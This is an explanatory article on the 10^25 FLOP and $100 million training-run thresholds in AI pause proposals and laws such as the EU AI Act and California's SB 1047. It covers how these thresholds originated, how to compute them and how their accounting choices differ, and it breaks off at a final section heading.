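# The 10^25 FLOP and $100 million limits on AI training runs in pause proposals

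## How training runs are measured, and what a limit on them is

An AI pause is a halt, usually by law or treaty, to the development of AI systems beyond some level of capability. The best-known pause proposals would stop the largest training runs, the computing processes that produce new models, and leave most other work on AI alone. This requires a limit on the size of a run. Two limits that recur in the debate are 10^25 computing operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) and $100 million in cost.

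The most famous call for a pause set no limit in FLOP or dollars. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 that gathered more than 31,000 signatures, called on AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter did not define "powerful", and outsiders could not easily define it in terms of compute, since OpenAI had not published how much computing it took to train GPT-4, its newest model at the time.

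Nine days later, Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) responded to the complaint that nobody knows what the phrase means. It said that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not name one. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a think-tank commentary published soon after the letter, made the complaint more fully. It asked what size would trigger the moratorium, by what metric, and who would do the measuring. It also asked whether anyone could write a size rule without loopholes, and whether the rule would cover related techniques that make powerful AI possible with less training. Engineers already had a usable metric, but closing the loopholes is harder.

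### What happens in a training run

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training repeatedly exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters in response (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). For a language model, the data come as tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

Developers usually train a model in two stages, pre-training and post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes both in unusual detail. In pre-training, the largest model learned to predict the next token across 15.6 trillion tokens of text. In post-training, Meta tuned it to follow instructions and get better at tasks such as coding. Post-training means any further training of an existing model, for example by fine-tuning (more training on a smaller, chosen set of data) or reinforcement learning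 (training in which good results earn a reward).

A legal text needs a definition of a training run that developers cannot avoid by renaming a stage of training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It excludes running a finished model to answer questions, because that does not change the parameters.

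### Counting the operations

The size of a training run is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a data centre. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it executes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

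Limits on training runs are set in FLOP and limits on hardware in FLOP/s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps the total FLOP of each training run and requires monitoring of any cluster faster than 16 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. The hardware rule helps enforce the training rule. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that pace, 10^25 would take twenty years, which is too slow for anyone trying to break the limit on an unmonitored cluster.

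For most language models, a rule of thumb gives the total without any knowledge of the hardware:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, explains the factor of 6 on its methods page, *Estimation*. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP, bringing the total to 6. With Meta's figures, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total Meta reported.

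The rule needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. Epoch AI counts only these active parameters.

The rule also implies a direct trade, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) makes explicit: on a fixed budget of FLOP, twice the parameters leaves half the tokens. To find out what sort of model 10^25 FLOP buys, one therefore has to pick a ratio. The usual choice is 20 tokens per parameter. It goes back to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model built to get the lowest prediction error from a given amount of computing. The table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Chinchilla at 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or about 19 to one. With P for the number of parameters and 20P for the number of tokens:

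10^25 = 6 × P × 20P = 120 × P²

P = √(10^25 / 120) ≈ 2.9 × 10^11

A run of 10^25 FLOP could train a model of about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. This is consistent with the infrastructure model in *MLSYSIM* (2026), which gives 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens for a run of 10^24 FLOP, because ten times the compute raises each figure by the square root of ten.

Developers often depart from this ratio. Meta used nearly 39 tokens per parameter for its largest Llama 3 model, and at that ratio 10^25 FLOP would yield a model of about 210 billion parameters. Meta used far more tokens per parameter for its smaller models, because extra training improves a small model's performance without raising the cost of running it. A FLOP limit restricts only the product of model size and amount of training data, so a developer can still choose the size of the model.

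### From operations to chips, time and money

The size of a run can also come from the hardware. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the formula:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for data from other chips. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30% to 50%. For the main stage of Llama 3's pre-training, Meta measured 400 trillion FLOP/s per H100 across 16,384 chips, a utilisation of 41%. That is a reasonable speed to assume for an H100 in a large run, and at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s the conversion is short:

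10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

How long the run lasts depends on how many chips share the work.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 790 years |
| 16 | about 50 years |
| 1,000 | about 290 days |
| 16,384 | about 18 days |
| 100,000 | about 3 days |

The table assumes the same speed per chip at every cluster size, so it understates how long bigger clusters take. Meta's utilisation fell from 43% to 41% when it went from 8,192 chips to 16,384. The total rises to about 9.4 million chip-hours at 30% utilisation and falls to 5.6 million at 50%. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take twenty years, compared with fifty in the table, because they assume 50% utilisation and an 8-bit number format in which an H100 works about twice as fast. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever the format, so a developer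 who switches to the faster format reaches a FLOP limit sooner.

Multiplying a training run's chip-hours by the hourly rent per chip gives its computing cost. For a given chip and rent, cost is proportional to the amount of computation, so a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about ten times as much as one of 10^25 FLOP. A dollar limit and a FLOP limit can therefore allow the same size of run on a given day, but the sizes they allow will diverge as prices change.

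The figures of 290 billion parameters and 6.9 million chip-hours rest on these assumptions:

- a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token
- 6 FLOP per parameter per token
- 20 training tokens per parameter
- 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s sustained on each H100

### What goes into the total

The arithmetic is simple once someone has decided which computing to count, and the Brookings question about loopholes applies to that decision. The Commission's general rule for its 10^25 line is to include everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic training data and keeps the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. The total excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments and exploratory research. In distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an older "parent" model, it also excludes the parent's training.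 Developers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%, so one could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the line, when the true total is nearly 1.2 × 10^25.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total when they wrote, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Many companies also fine-tune the same model, and each would have to measure its compute again if fine-tuning counted. But they also report that post-training and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Leaving these out does little harm if crossing the limit only leads to an inspection, because the inspectors can test the improved model. Under a ban, however, a developer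 could stop pre-training just below the limit and keep improving the model. Scher and colleagues count post-training as training and add a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for it, chiefly to prevent large modifications of existing models.

### Prohibition and oversight thresholds

A prohibition threshold is a size above which the rules ban a training run. An oversight threshold is a size above which the run or the model remains legal, but the developer must report it, obtain a licence or accept monitoring. 10^25 FLOP has served as both, so readers cannot tell from the number alone which kind a law or proposal contains.

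The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as an oversight threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk". The threshold itself doesn't forbid the training run, but the developer has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) uses the same figure as the threshold for a ban. Its proposed treaty would allow the training of general AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" only if their safety can be guaranteed. The treaty defines that phrase, which the 2023 letter did not, as covering any system that has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is expected by its developers to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the European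 and PauseAI figures close together in its survey of thresholds, although the European figure leads to paperwork and testing and PauseAI's would lead to a ban.

PauseAI's proposal also has an oversight threshold. An international agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size, and the group gives 1 billion parameters as an example. Parameter count is a loose guide to the size of a run. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters takes only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train. The Commission analysed a real model of the same size that took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, over five thousand times as much. Another model it analysed has 600 million parameters and would not need approval at that threshold, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

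PauseAI's test of expected capabilities comes closest to what the signatories of the 2023 letter seem to have had in mind. Scher and colleagues would also prefer a limit based on capabilities, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before its developer trains it, whereas the developer can estimate the FLOP in advance from the planned number of parameters and tokens. They also cite an arms control agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. In their view, such numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words.

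Heim and Koessler agree that an easily measured quantity gives developers legal certainty about whether a rule covers them. But compute is a crude proxy for risk, so they would use a threshold as an initial filter and leave most decisions about safety measures to later evaluations of the model. They also say that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. By that reasoning, 10^25 FLOP is harder to defend as a threshold for a ban than as one for reporting.

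## Where the 10^25 FLOP figure came from

The EU's AI Act made the figure of 10^25 FLOP prominent. Negotiators settled on it in December 2023, and the Commission explained that it covered the most advanced existing models, whose capabilities nobody yet understood well enough. Campaigners for a pause then used the same number for a different purpose, and American lawmakers chose a threshold ten times higher.

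### How the European threshold works

The EU AI Act's extra duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to things like public health, safety or security. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure before release, so the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as one of several approximations of capability and 10^25 FLOP as an "initial threshold".

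A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Commission, the developer can argue in its notification that the model falls short of the most advanced models or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The extra duties end if the Commission agrees; otherwise they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

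There are also two lower compute thresholds. A model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose only if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model trained with 10^25.

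The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without full new legislation. The Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from the final days of the negotiations, "empowered" it to do so in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware. But its current guidance says it must adjust the threshold when technological developments make this necessary.

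The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold. According to its set of questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the aim of updating is to continue to "single out the most advanced models", so the threshold should usually rise as developers train bigger models. A ban meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach would need a limit that falls as developers learn to reach those capabilities with less compute. If a pause adopted the European number and its updates, its limit could rise when it needed to fall.

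The Commission has been slow to use this power. Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported in 2025 that policymakers were considering a new threshold after the Chinese company DeepSeek became widely known that January. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules, including with fines, on 2 August 2026.

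### How the negotiators got there

AI companies and researchers proposed compute thresholds before the EU had one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, traces proposals from AI companies to May 2023, when OpenAI's leaders suggested a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft suggested that compute might be the best available way to decide which models to regulate. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gave a specific figure, 10^26 FLOP, as an example of a simple rule for identifying models that might have dangerous capabilities.

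The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no such threshold. It regulated AI mainly by use, with stricter rules for uses such as hiring or law enforcement. General-purpose models fit badly into that scheme because one model can serve thousands of uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for obligations on all "foundation models", the term then common for large models that other products build on. By late October, negotiators from the Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, seemed close to a compromise with stricter rules only for the most powerful models. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* noted that these rules would mainly affect leading developers, most of them outside Europe.

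The compromise nearly collapsed. France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements, and the French developer Mistral AI complained loudly about the burden of compliance, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre that followed the talks. Google (2023) had already argued in an October lobbying paper that thresholds based on FLOP, training data or number of users were unsuitable. It wanted rules only for high-risk uses, plus a code of practice for the most advanced models.

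Negotiators debated the number late in the process. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the deal, reports that they considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a hundred-thousand-fold range. A threshold of 10^21 would have put many modest models in the stricter tier, while 10^26 would probably have covered no model that existed at the time. The early December draft set the threshold at 10^25, and Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a press report on 7 December that negotiators had provisionally agreed on it. They reached a political deal on the whole Act the next day.

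### Was the line drawn around GPT-4?

A common explanation is that the negotiators wanted to catch GPT-4 and its closest rivals and leave almost everyone else alone. Testing this requires an estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI puts it at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the threshold. The main evidence is a set of leaked details that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in July 2023, which described about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at around a third of their peak speed. Taking the middle of those ranges:

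25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.34 × (8.2 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The leaked details may be inaccurate, but GPT-4 would fall below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold only if they overstated its total training compute by more than a factor of two.

Just after the deal, the European Commission justified the 10^25 FLOP threshold in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), questions and answers dated 11 December, by saying that it "captures the currently most advanced GPAI models", which it identified as GPT-4 and "likely" Google DeepMind's Gemini. It added that models above the threshold could pose systemic risks because their capabilities were not yet well enough understood. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar who commented on the deal that month, gave nearly the same list, with GPT-4, potentially Gemini, and perhaps one or two others. Hacker considered this coverage too narrow and the threshold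 too high.

Of the round powers of ten under discussion, 10^25 is also the only one that separates GPT-4 from the largest models of the year before. PaLM, Google's largest language model of 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, so its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered PaLM, and one of 10^26 would have been nearly five times too high to cover GPT-4.

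At the Commission's press conference, however, officials said that the rules "were not written with certain companies in mind" and that companies were best placed to assess whether their models qualified, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. The officials did say that they had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, but the negotiators had reportedly not discussed whether it applied to existing ones. That is hard to reconcile with the questions and answers, which named two existing models.

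The accounts are compatible if the negotiators agreed to cover the most advanced class of model and officials checked afterwards which products were in it. Or officials may not have wanted to say in public that they had aimed a law at two American companies. The aim of covering the most advanced models is well documented, as is the Commission's belief that GPT-4 was above the line. It is a good inference, but still an inference, that the negotiators picked 10^25 because of GPT-4's compute. The claim that they wanted to catch "little else" is weaker. It describes the threshold's effect in December 2023 and matches what observers expected of the stricter tier, but the Commission did not give it as a reason.

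On any of these readings, the number marks where the frontier of AI stood in 2023, not a level at which anyone had found models to be dangerous. The Commission argued that nobody understood these models well enough, which is a good reason to require tests. The same argument could also support a ban, if developers should not build what they don't understand, but the ban would then apply at whatever size the frontier had reached, rather than at 10^25 FLOP in particular.

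### What pause proposals do with the number

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. For the four that specify thresholds, it separates the level at which each proposal prohibits an activity from the level at which it requires a licence or monitoring.

| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed |
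| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |

Three of the four proposals use 10^25 FLOP as a threshold, but only one bans training above it. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) would let a developer exceed 10^25 FLOP with a licence and would prohibit training only above 10^27, almost fifty times the estimate for GPT-4. Both would also require an authority to approve large runs before they begin, so their use of 10^25 is stricter than Europe's, which requires no permission to train.

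The higher ban fits the aims of the two works. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, for 20 years. Aguirre wants to prevent both superintelligence and systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while allowing AI that works as a tool. Neither aim requires stopping at GPT-4, but PauseAI's ban starts at GPT-4's level, so its limit is naturally near GPT-4's compute. Most of the hundredfold gap between the two bans therefore seems to come from disagreement about which systems are too dangerous to build, which more accurate FLOP measurements would not settle.

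The proposals in the table also differ in their speed limits. Hardware running at Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s at peak speed, would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach 10^27 FLOP. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, it would take under four months. The same ratios hold at the licensing level. Under Miotti and colleagues' proposal, it would therefore be slow to reach the limit on total training compute as well as illegal to exceed it, while Aguirre's proposal relies mainly on the FLOP limit. Both times assume 100% utilisation, so real runs would take longer.

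Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit, above which training is prohibited, but their entry for Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) needs a correction, or at least a caveat. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system of hardware controls, chip tracking and legal restrictions for halting training above some threshold. When Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss where to set the threshold, they say that regulatory proposals often cite figures such as 10^25 FLOP "as an initial ceiling", and that crossing these figures would "trigger higher scrutiny". They are describing other people's proposals, and the consequence they mention is scrutiny rather than prohibition.

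Some evidence supports the stricter reading. The word "ceiling" suggests a limit that nobody may exceed, and the purpose of the Pause Button is to make large runs impossible. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers and presumably knows what the first one meant. Another co-author, Joep Meindertsma, is from PauseAI, whose treaty uses 10^25 FLOP for a ban. Still, the passage on thresholds does not commit the paper to a ban.

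Al Ramiah and colleagues are more definite about why the trigger should be compute. They argue that tests for dangerous capabilities can find only the dangers testers thought to look for, whereas a compute limit does not depend on knowing how a model might fail. They considered adding measures such as memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, which affect how much of a cluster's theoretical speed a developer can use, but judged these too complicated and variable for a clear trigger. They also note that FLOP thresholds build on existing policy, and they name the AI Act and the American executive order. This is direct evidence that pause advocates took the metric from oversight laws.

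Under the proposal, an expert panel would revise the threshold regularly, and would adjust it when a new model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. Capability tests would therefore still be needed to recalibrate the limit. The proposal does not specify which tests to use, and suggests a substantial safety margin because current tests are imprecise.

### The American line at 10^26

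The United States set a threshold first, in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. European negotiators were still debating their own threshold at the time. They considered figures as high as 10^26 but chose a lower one.

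The American threshold for reporting was ten times the European threshold for regulation, high enough that it covered no existing model. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released in 2024, were both above the European threshold but below the American one. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 910 billion parameters, which would take Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s about six months.

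Clark (2024) wrote in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that developers who crossed either the European or the US threshold would spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies. Developers of a model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would deal only with European agencies.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the number also appeared in other American texts. California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024, began with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and legislators later added a cost test. Pistillo and colleagues note that the final version also covered models made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

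A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving computation into post-training. Developers must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, and the largest companies must also publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

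Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used 10^26 again in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill they introduced in September 2025. It goes further than the California law, because developers would have to submit models above the threshold to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and could not release them without complying. Even so, none of these American texts uses 10^26 to ban a training run.

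## Where the $100 million figure came from, and how it differs from 10^25 FLOP

The $100 million figure entered legislation through American state bills, which paired it with 10^26 operations rather than Europe's 10^25. On newer hardware, $100 million and 10^25 FLOP are far apart. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, and $100 million pays for a run seven times larger. The two limits can look equivalent because GPT-4 is a little above both.

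### What GPT-4 cost

At an MIT event in April 2023, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million. He replied, "It's more than that," according to Wired. Altman did not say what the figure included.

Outside estimates of the computing cost alone are lower. SemiAnalysis, which published the leaked details of GPT-4's training, put the final run at about $63 million, assuming $1 per hour for each A100 chip. That figure excludes experiments, failed runs, data and staff. Stanford's AI Index for 2024 estimated $78 million, based on cloud rental prices. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated $40 million by spreading the hardware's purchase price over its useful life, taking the run's share, and adding the cost of energy. It put the full purchase price at about $800 million.

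These figures can all be roughly right because they count different things. But if a law didn't define "cost", a developer could choose among them, and GPT-4 would fall above or below a $100 million limit depending on the choice.

GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it cost slightly more than $100 million, each 10^25 FLOP cost around $50 million, so the $100 million limit allowed only about twice as much computing as the 10^25 FLOP limit for that model. The gap has since widened because newer chips do more computing per dollar.

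### The cost tests in California and New York

Senator Scott Wiener's original draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 had no cost test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models that could be expected to perform about as well. The second category was meant to keep up with better training methods, but it could have applied to a small company that matched a large model cheaply. Amendments removed that category and added the $100 million threshold.

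The version of the bill that reached Governor Newsom covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars". A model had to exceed both thresholds for the bill to apply. Developers were to calculate the cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. For fine-tuned versions of covered models, the bill set a lower compute threshold and a cost threshold of $10 million, and both had to be exceeded.

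From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the $100 million threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. Even if the agency had cut the computing threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a model that cost $50 million to train would have stayed outside the law.

Wiener wanted the $100 million test to assure start-ups and academics that the bill did not cover them, because they can check a budget without counting operations. A university with $5 million to spend on computing knows it can't cross a $100 million line, but it can't be sure of staying under a FLOP limit, because the same money buys more FLOP each year. Newsom criticised the focus on cost in his veto message, arguing that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

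New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act used the same pair of numbers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, "the compute cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars", so a model again had to exceed both. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. Its duties applied to developers who had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, and it exempted accredited universities doing academic research.

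Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with legislators that brought it close to California's Senate Bill 53. Both laws keep the threshold of 10^26 operations. They use a developer's annual revenue instead of the cost of a training run, and reserve their heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easier to audit than training cost. The test still exempts universities and most start-ups from those duties, but it also exempts a company that has raised billions of dollars from investors and has nothing on sale yet.

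The $100 million test was a way of deciding which developers should do paperwork, so it makes sense to base it on what they can afford. It suits a pause less well, because a pause is supposed to stop dangerous training, and paying less for computing doesn't make a model safer.

### What $100 million buys

At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per H100, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours, so the computing costs:

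6.9 million chip-hours × $2 = about $14 million

At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for 50 million chip-hours, enough for 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That total depends on the rent, which varies with the provider and the length of the contract.

| Rent per H100-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | FLOP for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $7 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $2 | $14 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
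| $3 | $21 million | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| $4 | $28 million | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| $14.40 | $100 million | 10^25 |

Training with 10^25 FLOP would cost $100 million only if renting a chip cost $14.40 an hour, about seven times the $2 rate. At any lower price, the FLOP limit is stricter.

Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, did a similar calculation in 2024 to compare the European and American thresholds. Clark also assumed $2 per H100-hour, but used the faster 8-bit number format and assumed 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. That gave $6.9 million for 10^25 FLOP and $69 million for 10^26. Clark then multiplied both by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster problems and "general screwups", giving about $10 million and $104 million. On the older A100 chips, at 80 cents an hour and without that allowance, 10^26 FLOP came to $119 million.

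By this arithmetic, 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, so the compute and cost thresholds that California and New York paired were nearly equivalent. Small differences in the assumptions determined which one mattered. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s and $2 an hour, 10^26 FLOP costs $139 million, so a model that crossed the compute threshold had already crossed the cost threshold. At Clark's faster speed and without the allowance for mishaps, a run needed 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to cost $100 million, so the cost threshold decided whether a model was covered.

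Clark also thought the difference between $10 million and $100 million would matter a good deal in practice. Very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run in 2024, but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including Mistral in France. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had expected. A ban at 10^25 FLOP would affect the same companies, but they would have to stop training at that scale.

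### Joining the two with "and" or "or"

A pause that used both numbers could ban runs that exceed either limit, or only runs that exceed both. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the first rule would limit developers to 10^25 FLOP and the second would let them go up to 7.2 × 10^25.

The training run for Meta's largest Llama 3 model was well over the 10^25 FLOP limit but well under the $100 million limit. It took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 26 million chip-hours at the speed assumed above, which would cost $53 million. Meta's model card lists 30.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $62 million.

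| Run | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Ban with "or" | Ban with "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | $7 million | allowed | allowed |
| Llama 3, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | $53 million to $62 million | banned | allowed |
| 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | banned | banned |

"And" and "or" swap places if the rule says what is permitted instead of what is banned. "Developers may train models that use less than 10^25 FLOP and cost less than $100 million" is the strict version, because a legal run has to meet both conditions. A summary that gives both numbers but not the original sentence could describe either the strict rule or the lenient one.

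The state bills applied only when both the computing and the cost limits were exceeded, which suits a law meant to leave small developers alone. In a ban, requiring both would defeat most of the purpose of the FLOP limit, because it would allow runs above 10^25 FLOP that cost less than $100 million, and there will be more of those as computing gets cheaper. If exceeding either limit were enough, the $100 million limit would rarely matter, because a run that costs that much in computing but stays under 10^25 FLOP would have to be extraordinarily inefficient.

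The $100 million figure might still help inspectors check the compute that developers report. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP and its invoices show $100 million of chip rental for the run, an inspector has good reason to recount the operations. But a rule requiring developers to report their spending could serve this purpose without a second limit.

### What counts as cost

A cost test needs a set of accounting rules, and the choices can move a run by a factor of two or more.

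The most obvious problem is that a training run is harder to price when a company owns its chips than when it rents them, because it may have bought the chips years earlier and used them for other projects too. The $40 million and $78 million estimates for GPT-4 differ mainly because of this distinction between owning and renting. Companies that own data centres could also charge their own research teams any internal price they liked. A state-owned cloud provider could do the same for a favoured developer, which would be a particular problem for an international treaty.

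SB 1047 dealt with this by using the market price instead of what the developer had paid. The Chinese company DeepSeek did something similar in the 2024 technical report on its V3 model, where it multiplied 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get the famous figure of $5.6 million. The figure is an estimate based on that rent, not a record of what DeepSeek paid, and DeepSeek stated in the report that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

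Market prices also vary, and an hour on demand normally costs more than an hour under a long contract. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP needs about 35 million chip-hours, which would cost $69 million at $2 per chip-hour and $139 million at $4. Developers who are allowed to make a reasonable assessment of the average price therefore have a strong incentive to choose the lower one, which would keep this run under the $100 million limit.

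Cost estimates also depend on whether failed runs are counted. Clark's allowance of 50% for them would raise the cost of 10^25 FLOP from $14 million to $21 million. Counting them seems fair when judging how much money a developer has, but a crashed run that contributed nothing to the finished model should not count when judging how capable that model might be. The European Commission's method of counting FLOP leaves out failed experiments.

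Cottier and colleagues found that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing the leading models they studied. Both state bills counted only computing. If a law also counted staff, and they made up the same share of the total, the $21 million would become roughly $30 million to $40 million. That is two to three times the original $14 million, but at this rental price it is still far below the $100 million limit.

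People also disagree about what to include in a FLOP count, as the Commission's guidelines show. But the number of operations in a training run does not depend on who owns the chips or change when a contract is renegotiated.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

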